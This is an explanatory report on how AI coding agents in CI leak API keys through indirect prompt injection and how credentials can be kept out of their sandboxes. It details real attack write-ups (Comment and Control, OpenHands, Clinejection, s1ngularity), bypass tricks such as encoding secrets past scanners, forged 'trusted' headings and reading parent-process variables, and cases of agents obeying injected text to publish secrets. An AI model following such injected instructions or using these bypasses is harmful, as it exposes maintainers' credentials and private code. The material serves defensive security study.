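# Giving AI Coding Agents Access to Remote Services Without Giving Them API Keys

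## Why is an API key inside an agent's sandbox a risk?

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and calls services over the internet. Programs call a service through its application programming interface (API), and most of these services require an API key, a secret string sent with each request to identify the account it comes from. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes giving the key directly to the agent's process as the usual practice.

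Putting an API key inside an agent's sandbox is dangerous because much of what agents read was written by strangers, and a model may follow instructions it finds there. An agent that can read the key could be told to send it to someone else. Engineers have therefore designed systems that let the agent use the service while the key stays somewhere the agent cannot read.

### How a coding agent works

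A language model only turns text into more text, so a program around it, called the harness, opens files and contacts servers for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command to list a directory. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

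Lecture slides from UT Austin describe Claude Code as the harness and Claude Fable 5 as the model inside it. The model can only request a test run; the harness starts the test program, and the result ("2 failed, 14 passed") becomes part of the model's next input. Further tools usually come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a separate program, called an MCP server, provide tools to the harness. The harness can list these tools for the model and call them on its behalf.

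The shell matters more for security than a coding agent's other tools. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts the effects of an agent's tools into reading files, writing files and executing commands, and calls execution the broadest. An unrestricted command runs with the privileges of the person who started the agent, so it can read secrets, reach the network, install packages or rewrite a project's history.

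For that reason, vendors run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the code can reach. *Sandboxing*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, explains why both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which allow logins to other machines. Without the file limit, it could tamper with system files to regain network access.

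A sandbox can restrict an agent less than the name suggests. With Claude Code's default settings, sandboxed commands can write only inside the project directory, but they can read the entire computer apart from certain denied directories. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while a separate permission system controls the built-in file tools. Codex has a similar gap. Bolin notes that its sandbox does not apply to tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox also does not protect a key that somebody has deliberately put inside it, and code in the sandbox can't use a key in the ordinary way unless the key is there.

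### Agents in continuous integration

Many agents now run in continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that a code repository runs on each change, where nobody watches them as a developer usually would on a laptop. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub Actions, the CI system of the code-hosting site GitHub, works. A project's maintainers write workflow files, each of which names the events that start it, such as a new pull request (a proposed change to the code) or a new issue (a bug report or a request). When one of these events occurs, GitHub starts a job on a machine called the runner, and the job works through its steps in order. The job can read the event's details, including the title and body of an issue, and the workflow's author can insert that text into a command or a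 model's prompt.

Maintainers want agents here because much of project upkeep is reading what people send in and deciding what to do with it. When GitHub (2026) opened its own product for this, Agentic Workflows, to the public in June, it named issue triage (sorting and labelling new reports), analysing failed CI runs and updating documentation as typical jobs. The practice was already common. A September 2026 code search in *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's.

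CI makes an agent more exposed. In the fully automated set-ups that Isbarov and colleagues study, an outside contribution starts the agent before any maintainer has approved the run. If maintainers had to approve each run, they could block attacks by withholding approval, but the contributions they refused would also go without the automated service. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, the reusable building blocks of workflows, and found that only 21 gave explicit control over who could invoke them.

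The agent also inherits all of the job's credentials. GitHub cautions that running an agent's command-line program directly in an ordinary workflow often gives it more permission than the task needs.

### Keys, tokens and where they sit

A token here is a credential that a service issues to a program, and it serves the same purpose as a key. (It is unrelated to the tokens into which a language model splits text.) Most keys and tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), internet standard RFC 6750, defines a bearer token as one that "any party in possession of the token" can use in any way that any other party in possession can. The holder does not have to prove control of a separate cryptographic key. A program puts the string in a header of its web request, and the server answers if the string is valid.

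The same document warns that programs must not leak bearer tokens to unintended parties, who would be able to use them. Jones and Hardt call this the primary security consideration and base more specific advice on it, including that issuers should make tokens that expire within an hour and work only for the intended service. This advice limits the damage from a leak but doesn't prevent one, and many real credentials don't follow it. One example is GitHub's personal access tokens, which users create from their own accounts. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* compares them to passwords and recommends adding an expiry date, but GitHub removes a token automatically only after a year without use.

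Programs generally find their keys in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Any program in the same environment can read both, which is convenient but also means that an agent running there can read the keys. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that in an ordinary GitHub Actions job, such secrets are visible to every process on the runner. There may also be copies that nobody thought about. Isbarov and colleagues found that the standard step for fetching a repository's files also writes the job's GitHub token into a git configuration file, in an encoding that anyone can reverse.

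Keys also end up in the text the model processes. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that when a user pastes a key into a chat, it goes into conversation histories, logs and memory stores, which are built to retain data, and sometimes into the code the agent generates. Even an agent that calls no outside service needs one credential, because the harness has to authenticate to the company that runs the model.

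Jin and colleagues note that an agent holding a bearer credential can both use it and reveal it, and that the credential itself provides no way to allow only its use.

### Indirect prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material a model reads, and the model follows it as if its user had written it. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a web page, a file or an issue. The programmer and writer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older database attack that also depends on mixing trusted instructions and untrusted data in one string.

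The weakness follows from the agent loop, in which the harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, file contents and command output into one sequence before the model runs. Models have no reliable way to tell the instructions in that sequence from the data (Nakibly and Babo, 2026, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*). Developers do label the parts. Codex, for instance, marks each item with a role, such as "developer" or "user", that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the model is only trained to respect these labels and may not always do so, and no separate program enforces them.

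In a session that a developer starts, Bouras and colleagues trust the developer's request, the configured system prompt and the developer's private settings. They treat everything from the repository or from a command's output as untrusted. That includes comments in source files, the README, the instruction files that some harnesses load automatically, and even test output, since whoever can change a test can change what it prints.

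GitHub issues are an especially easy way to attack an agent, because anyone with an account can write one on a public project, where the maintainers' agent may read it. Attackers can also hide text from people by putting it in HTML comments, which GitHub never displays but an agent receives when it fetches the raw text. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, dating from August 2025 to September 2026, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks (about one in 3.3 million items), 19 of which tried to steal the agent's secrets.

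So the attacks are rare, at least in this form. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out injections in plain view and draws partly on an archive with known gaps. The attackers also chose their targets with some care. In 24 cases they addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and in 9 they named that agent's tools or output fields, which they could have learned only by reading the project's workflow files. A prominent project that advertises its triage agent should therefore expect a higher rate of attack than one in 3.3 million.

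### What a theft requires

An attacker can steal a key through injected text only if the text reaches the model, the agent can read the key, and the agent has a way to send it out. An agent that can post public comments can leak a key in one, perhaps in encoded form, without connecting to the attacker's server. Researchers have extracted credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot agents in GitHub Actions, using only pull request titles and issue comments.

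The list adapts one that Willison (2025) popularized in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison advises users never to combine all three in one agent. Isbarov and colleagues apply the idea to CI agents, whose job often gives them all three.

Willison's trifecta involves private data in general, such as emails, source code or customer records, whereas the theft of a key requires only a readable credential. Moving the key out of the agent's reach makes that theft impossible, but the trifecta can remain complete because the agent may still be able to fetch private records through the service that the key unlocks.

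### An example: acme's triage agent

Suppose a company, acme, has a public repository, acme/app, and a private one, acme/billing. Whenever someone files an issue on acme/app, a workflow starts an agent. The agent reads the issue, runs the tests to check whether the reported bug is real, and posts its findings in one comment.

GitHub automatically creates a token for every workflow job and restricts it to the repository that contains the workflow. The agent could not have opened acme/billing with that token. But when the tests needed a file from another private repository, an engineer at acme replaced it with a classic personal access token from a personal account. That type of token gives access to every repository its owner can reach in the organisation, including acme/billing. The engineer's token is in an environment variable on the runner.

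A stranger files an issue that reads mostly like a normal bug report but includes an instruction to the agent. The workflow inserts the whole text into the prompt, and the model follows the instruction.

If the instruction is to reveal the token, the agent reads the environment variable and puts the value in its comment. The stranger copies it and can then browse acme/billing from a laptop, with any program, until the token expires or someone at acme revokes it. Kenney and colleagues stress that a thief can replay long-lived bearer tokens outside the original agent, session and company.

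The instruction could also have the agent fetch a file from acme/billing and quote it in the comment, which would put acme's private code on a public page even though the token never leaves the runner. The stranger can do only what the agent's tools allow while it is running, but that may be enough. Even a hijacked agent without any secrets could, as GitHub notes, flood the maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests.

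In the first case the stranger steals the key, and in the second they misuse the access it gives. Acme can prevent the theft by keeping the key outside the sandbox and either having a proxy add it to outgoing requests or giving the agent's code an object that stands for the service. This would not prevent the misuse, because the key allowed every call the agent made.

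## How does injected text get an agent to give up a key?

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), published in April, describes three attacks on coding agents in GitHub Actions. In each, text that an outsider could write on GitHub led an agent to publish credentials of the repository it worked for. The security engineer Aonan Guan found the first attack alone and developed the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

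The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for vulnerabilities; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues; and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code for issues assigned to it.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker wrote | Pull request title | Issue title and comments | Hidden HTML comment in an issue |
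| What started the agent | Opening the pull request | Posting the issue or comment | A developer assigning the issue |
| Secrets taken | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Gemini API key | Two GitHub tokens, a Copilot token, a job secret |
| How they left | Comment on the pull request | Comment on the issue | File committed to a pull request |
| Bounty | $100 (November 2025) | $1,337 | $500 (March 2026) |

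### Comment and Control

Claude Code Security Review pasted the title of each pull request into the model's prompt. Guan's title contained text that seemed to end the description of the pull request, followed by instructions to run commands. Anthropic had not limited which tools the model could use, and Claude's process inherited all of the job's environment variables, so a single command that lists running processes with their variables displayed both the Anthropic key and the job's GitHub token. Claude included the output in its review as a security finding, and the action posted the review as a comment, as it does for every pull request.

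The Gemini action built its prompt from an issue's title, body and comments, and placed them under a heading near the end. Below that heading, the researchers added their own, which falsely labeled the text after it as trusted. They pressed the request over several comments until the agent posted its Gemini key in public. Google's heading was only text in the prompt, so an outsider could write one that looked just as official.

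Copilot Agent was harder to attack. The researchers wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and hid the real instructions in an HTML comment, so a developer who assigned the issue to Copilot would have seen only the request. GitHub had also built three defences into the environment where the agent runs, and Guan got past all of them:

- GitHub removed sensitive variables from the environment of the agent's shell. The harness and an MCP server on the same machine kept theirs, and a command in the shell could read the variables of those other processes.
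- Before the agent pushes a commit, GitHub scans it for strings that look like its tokens. The agent had encoded the output first, so the scanner found no match.
- A firewall allowed connections only to approved hosts. One of these was github.com, because the agent delivers its work there.

The agent committed a 158-kilobyte file to a pull request. Guan downloaded and decoded it, and found four credentials, all from the MCP server's process.

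### Why the attacker needed no server

Attackers who control hijacked machines usually run a "command and control" server, which sends out orders and collects stolen data. The name Comment and Control is a pun on this, since the attacker used GitHub for both, writing the order in a title or a comment and reading the result on the same site. The agent could post there because posting was part of its job, and anyone monitoring the runner for connections to unfamiliar servers would have noticed nothing.

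In the Claude case, the credentials also appeared in the job's log. Guan considers the log the stealthier way to get them out because maintainers rarely read it. The attacker can afterwards change the pull request's title back to something like a typo fix, close the pull request and delete the bot's comment, according to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), the Register article that broke the story.

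Guan argues that these attacks differ from ordinary indirect prompt injection. Someone who plants text on a web page has to wait until a user asks an agent to read that page, whereas opening a pull request or an issue starts the workflow immediately. The model makes the same mistake in either case, but an attacker who can start the workflow can also choose the target and the moment, and try again if the first wording fails.

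Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. When a pull request from a fork starts a workflow, GitHub by default withholds the repository's secrets from that workflow, so the pull request attack works only where maintainers have chosen a trigger that makes the secrets available anyway. Guan says such repositories exist but gives no count. GitHub does not withhold secrets from workflows that start when someone files an issue.

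### What the vendors fixed

Guan reported the Claude attack to Anthropic in October 2025, demonstrating it with a harmless command that printed the current user's name. Anthropic asked whether the same method could reach GitHub tokens or its own API key, and he showed that it could. In November, Anthropic paid the bounty and raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 (critical) on the industry's ten-point scale. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue it could not reproduce, then reopened it after Guan sent filter code he had recovered from Copilot's own program. The code showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of theft.

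None of the three companies published an advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users who had locked their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the problem. Vulnerability scanners look for CVEs, so they will not flag these versions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

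The repairs were narrow. Anthropic blocked the command that lists processes. An update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google added warnings to Gemini's system prompt but did not change the agent's tools. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of its architecture and said it was looking for ways to restrict it. Anthropic also told Guan that its action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and it now advises maintainers to use the action only on trusted pull requests and to require approval before it runs for outside contributors.

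Guan objects that blocking one command achieves little because other commands reveal the same variables. He did not try a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so for that product the objection remains an inference, but a leak in a related product supports it. On 29 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported the leak in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose action for GitHub. Anthropic ran the shell in a sandbox without the secrets. But the tool for reading files ran inside the main process, which still had them, and Linux makes a process's environment variables available as a file. Microsoft's researchers had the agent read that file and return the Anthropic key in a slightly altered form, which neither the model nor GitHub's secret scanner treated as a key. Anthropic fixed this on 5 May by blocking access to the sensitive system files.

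Copilot Agent and Claude Code Action both removed secrets from the shell, but each harness still needed a key to call its model and kept that key in a process the agent could inspect by another route.

Isbarov and colleagues tested an attack on another copy of the key, the live GitHub token in the git configuration file. In a workflow that reviews pull requests with Codex, the text of a pull request led the agent to reveal the token. Maintainers can keep the token out of that file with one setting, but this removes only that copy. A similar attempt through the text of an issue failed against Claude and Gemini workflows, which Isbarov and colleagues attribute to the models' stronger resistance to direct requests for secrets in that context. This kind of resistance depends on the wording and on where the text appears, both of which the attacker chooses.

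### OpenHands

The simplest theft of this type needs only a web page and an image. The chat window in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent from All-Hands AI, displayed any image the agent included in a reply. The agent includes an image by giving its web address, which the user's browser fetches as soon as the reply appears. If the agent adds a secret to the end of the address, the secret reaches whoever runs the server.

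In Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, Johann Rehberger describes using this in 2025 to steal a GitHub token. He put instructions on a web page. The agent read the page, found the token in an environment variable in its container and wrote an image address containing the token. The user did not have to click on anything. Unlike Guan, Rehberger needed his own server to receive the image request.

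Rehberger's attack got past two defences. The model at first refused to look up the token and send it to a stranger, but complied when asked for text matching part of a token's usual format. OpenHands then recognised the token as a secret and masked it in the output. Rehberger had the agent encode the token first, so OpenHands no longer recognised it.

Rehberger reported the leak on 13 March 2025 and published it on 9 August, after several inquiries and with no fix in place. All-Hands AI replied that day. He recommends that the chat window load images only from trusted domains. That would stop the token from leaking through images, but the token would still be in the container, and an attacker who found another way to send it out could steal it.

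### Clinejection

The attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers, but others have tried the same thing on working projects. One of the hidden texts that Nakibly and Babo collected was a forged "instruction update" that told an issue-labeling agent to print its environment variables and call an external server. In early 2026, an attack of this kind on Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of users, led to a tampered release.

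On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up a workflow much like acme's, in which Claude read each new issue and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. Unlike acme's workflow, Cline's gave an attacker little to steal. Its GitHub token could only read the code and write to issues, and its only other secret was an Anthropic key. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) worked out how an attacker could get from this limited access to the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

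The workflow inserted the issue's title into the prompt. An attacker could claim in the title that Claude had to install a certain package before continuing. Installing a package runs its author's scripts, so the attacker's code would run without the model seeing what that code did. When Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, Claude installed the package every time.

The attacker's code could then tamper with GitHub's cache of downloaded packages, which saves jobs from fetching them again. Cline's triage job and its nightly release job shared one cache. A job cannot overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. The attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real packages, then put altered ones in their place. The release job would load these and run the attacker's code with the publishing tokens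 in its environment. These tokens were meant for test versions but could also publish ordinary ones.

Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without getting an answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour.

Someone else had already used it by then. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January, with an injected title modelled on those in Khan's test repository, which was public at the time. The account closed the issue five minutes later and renamed it "user error". Khan separately noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, of a type a tampered cache would cause.

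Cline replaced its publishing tokens after Khan's post but, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The company had checked its work on a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours, and a report on LWN (2026) puts downloads at about 4,000.

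Cline considers the harm to users low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was identical to the previous release. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point, but he disputes the low severity because someone could have used the same token to send real malware to everyone who updated.

Cline has since removed the triage agent and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. Its release job now authenticates to npm through GitHub each time it runs, so Cline no longer keeps a long-lived npm token that could be stolen.

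The publishing tokens were never in the triage agent's environment. The attacker could reach them because the agent's job could change files that a more privileged job later ran.

### s1ngularity

An earlier attack on npm packages also involved coding agents, but in a different role. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, and these stayed on npm for four hours. Nx has 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025).

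The attackers had stolen the publishing token through the title of a pull request, without involving a model. Strumpflohner explains for the Nx team in *S1ngularity* that a workflow copied the title into a shell script, and the shell ran the commands in it. The attackers used the permissions they gained to start the project's publishing job with their own script, which sent them the npm token. Unlike prompt injection, this attack and SQL injection both have a reliable remedy. Here, programmers can pass the title to the script as a separate value, so that the shell never interprets it as commands.

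The attackers used coding agents in the next stage. When a developer installed one of the malicious packages, a script collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started any it found with their permission checks turned off, and asked them to list files that might hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded the stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, so these attackers did not need a server to receive it either.

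The malware was already running on the developer's computer with the developer's privileges, and it gave the agent instructions in the place where a user would. The agent received nothing except those instructions, so this was not prompt injection through content, and stricter handling of issues and web pages would have made no difference.

The agents also contributed little to the result. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined leaked data from more than a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the three tools installed. Claude refused the task in almost a quarter of cases, and Gemini's default limits on which directories it can read stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the agents helped pick out, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000, mostly through the script's ordinary code.

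Those leaked secrets show why bearer credentials are risky. Almost 90 per cent of the GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories containing them. The attackers used such tokens to publish over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts.

### Using a key without reading it

Guan traces his attacks to a conflict within the agent's job, which requires it to have production secrets and also to process untrusted input. The untrusted input is hard to give up, since an agent that triages issues has to read them. But the agent's need for secrets is narrower than Guan's account suggests.

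Claude Code Security Review needed the Anthropic key for its harness to call the model. Copilot Agent needed a GitHub token to push its commits, and OpenHands needed one to work with its user's repositories. Cline's release job needed an npm credential to publish a package. In every case, a request had to reach a service with a valid credential attached. It didn't matter to the work which program attached it, so neither the model nor any command it ran needed access to the key itself.

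## Can model training, command checks and network allowlists stop the leak?

Developers often leave the key in the sandbox anyway, because existing programs expect to find it there. To keep it from leaking, they train the model to ignore injected instructions, check commands before the agent runs them, and let the sandbox contact only approved hosts. In 2026, vendors strengthened all three defences and researchers got past all three, in some cases on the vendors' own repositories.

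### Injection rates in 2026

AI companies measure how often injected text works on a new model and publish the results in a system card, a document describing their tests of the model. The rates below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests and from benchmarks by the security firm Gray Swan. They appear in reports by VentureBeat, the agency Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*) and TechRepublic (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

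| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
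| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the text to get around the defence, succeeded about a fifth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8.

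The tests differ too much to rank all the models by them. Opus 4.6 withstood every coding attack in February, but when it used a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's extra safeguards only reduced that to 57.1 per cent. The coding result was probably also due partly to the attacks used in that test, because Opus 4.8, a later model, did worse against adaptive attacks.

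Results on prompt injection tests have kept improving. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the best score so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Opus 5 beat it in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

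The Opus 5.5 card also reports that the model refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model compared. This matters for attacks like s1ngularity, in which malware instructed the agent in place of the user.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Its failure rate was about 75 times as high for indirect attacks, which arrive through material such as emails, web pages and code repositories. An attack through a GitHub issue is indirect. TechRepublic cautions that these percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

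### Repeated attempts

A low rate protects a key only if the attacker has few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

p(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If Fable 5's 0.41 per cent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an attacker has a 4 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 34 per cent in 100, and just over 50 per cent in 169. On the same assumption, GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77 per cent gives the attacker a 32 per cent chance in 10 attempts and 98 per cent in 100.

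Real attempts aren't independent, and the Opus 4.5 results suggest that the formula can overstate the danger. Given a 4.7 per cent success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38 per cent after 10 attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. Differences between targets could explain the gap. If half the test scenarios were unbreakable and each attempt on the other half succeeded 9.4 per cent of the time, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7 per cent, but the share of scenarios broken could never exceed 50 per cent. Some set-ups may therefore withstand many attempts, though a maintainer has no good way of knowing whether theirs is one of them.

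An attacker can also make many attempts, because anyone can open an issue for free. To avoid being noticed, the attacker can practise in a private repository. A public project's workflow files show which agent it runs and often the prompt, so the attacker can copy them and test different wordings for the price of the model calls. Khan tested his attack on Cline in a similar way, using a copy of the repository. Alternatively, the attacker can send one issue to each of 1,000 projects. At a success rate of 0.41 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 98 per cent.

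### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' original evaluations had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

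Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the most promising and revises them. In one version, a language model suggests the revisions. In another, the team trains the attacking model on the scores. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences by hand.

The defences failed in different ways:

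- Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for instance with special delimiters, so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions inside it. Ready-made attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95 per cent.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of injections. Its rate went from 2 per cent on the same benchmark's fixed attacks to 96 per cent.
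- Detectors screen text for injections with a separate, smaller model. Three of the four tested let through more than 90 per cent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much harmless text.
- MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool calls again, MELON concludes that injected text caused them. The attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of this method and 95 per cent with it.

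The automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time on a subset of scenarios that human contestants also tried, while the contestants collectively broke every one.

These numbers are not estimates for a current coding agent, because the study tested add-on defences on older models, gave its attackers generous computing budgets, and gave the attack on the detectors access to each detector's confidence score. Model training has also advanced since then. But the study's criticism of testing methods still applies. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who can study it, and even a strong test cannot prove that a defence is secure.

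A result from August 2026 illustrates this on a recent model, Opus 5. Claude Code has an "auto mode", which Anthropic had recently made the default and promotes as protection against injection. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that Rehberger found an attack on it that works about 80 per cent of the time. In a few of his runs, the agent tried to stop the harmful code and auto mode blocked it from doing so. The 80 per cent figure is compatible with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent rate in the table, because a benchmark averages over many attacks, while Rehberger looked for one that worked.

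The AI Now Institute got past auto mode and its equivalent in OpenAI's Codex, "auto-review", by spreading injected text through the source code of a software library. The agents, both in their standard configuration, were checking the library for security problems.

Model resistance is still worth having. It stops casual attacks and forces serious attackers to spend time on each target. It is also the only one of the three defences that acts before the agent does anything wrong, so when it works it prevents both theft and misuse of the key. But each attack has some chance of getting through, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A developer who relies on model resistance alone has to assume that an attack will eventually succeed.

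### Checking commands before they run

If the model follows an injected instruction, the harness can still refuse to carry it out. Elad Meged of Novee Security examined how well harnesses do this and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He tested each vendor's agent on the vendor's own repository with default settings, so that nobody could blame the results on a careless user (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*).

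Anthropic's Claude Code Action has a mode that starts when someone mentions Claude in an issue. Nobody is present to approve each command, so Anthropic had approved some in advance, including a few git commands. According to notes on the talk by Arent, 23 checks looked for the usual tricks for hiding one command inside another. Meged instead used an approved git command with an option that names another program to run, and the checks treated the name as harmless text. Through an issue on Anthropic's repository, he could extract the job's GitHub token, the Anthropic key and every other secret in the workflow.

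Anthropic responded by removing most shell commands. Claude Code still ran more than 40 commands without asking because they were listed as read-only. A second, shorter list confined commands to the project's directory, and those missing from it could read any file on the runner. Anthropic first replied that it had never intended this restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged then found a reporting option that copied tool call results into the job's summary page, and used it to publish the secrets. Anthropic then blocked this way of publishing them.

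Google used its Gemini CLI action, which approved every tool call automatically, to sort new issues on Gemini CLI's own repository. Google had removed the secrets from the agent's process but not from its parent process, where the agent could still read them, much as in Guan's attack on Copilot. The action also had a list of permitted commands, but according to Arent's notes, the check ran when Gemini CLI registered its tools and did not constrain what the agent later executed. By opening one issue, an outsider could have obtained the secrets and write access to a repository with over 100,000 stars.

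Another flaw in Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537, let an attacker bypass the sandbox by running code before it started. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, even though the folder could contain an outsider's files, such as those from a pull request. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, attributes the problem to the program that launches the sandbox. A crafted settings file could make this launcher run the attacker's code on the host machine. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 10, the maximum, and credits Meged and Devansh Batham with reporting it.

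Google fixed this in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of the action. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that maintainers now have to configure trust in a folder themselves when they run the tool without a user. Google says in its advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, that the update also tightens the list of permitted tools and may break existing workflows. These changes go further than blocking one command. The flaw had no CVE number at the time of the April report, and MITRE's catalogue entry dates from 24 June.

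In OpenAI's case, one agent could write the instructions for another. A workflow that looked for duplicate issues ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read the issue and classified it, an ordinary program checked the classification, and the second run, which had a GitHub token, applied the label. But injected text could get the first run to write to AGENTS.md, which Codex loads as instructions whenever it starts. The classification passed the check, and the second run followed the attacker's instructions with the token available. Cline's shared cache had the same weakness.

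OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to its protected files. The researchers warned that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable (Underhill, 2026, *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*).

According to Meged, all of these happen because one part of a product labels something safe and another part, with more power than the label accounts for, later relies on it. Vendors can fix each case once they know about it. Finding them all in advance is much harder, because a command check examines only the command's text, while the effect depends on how the shell and the called program interpret that text and on the files on disk.

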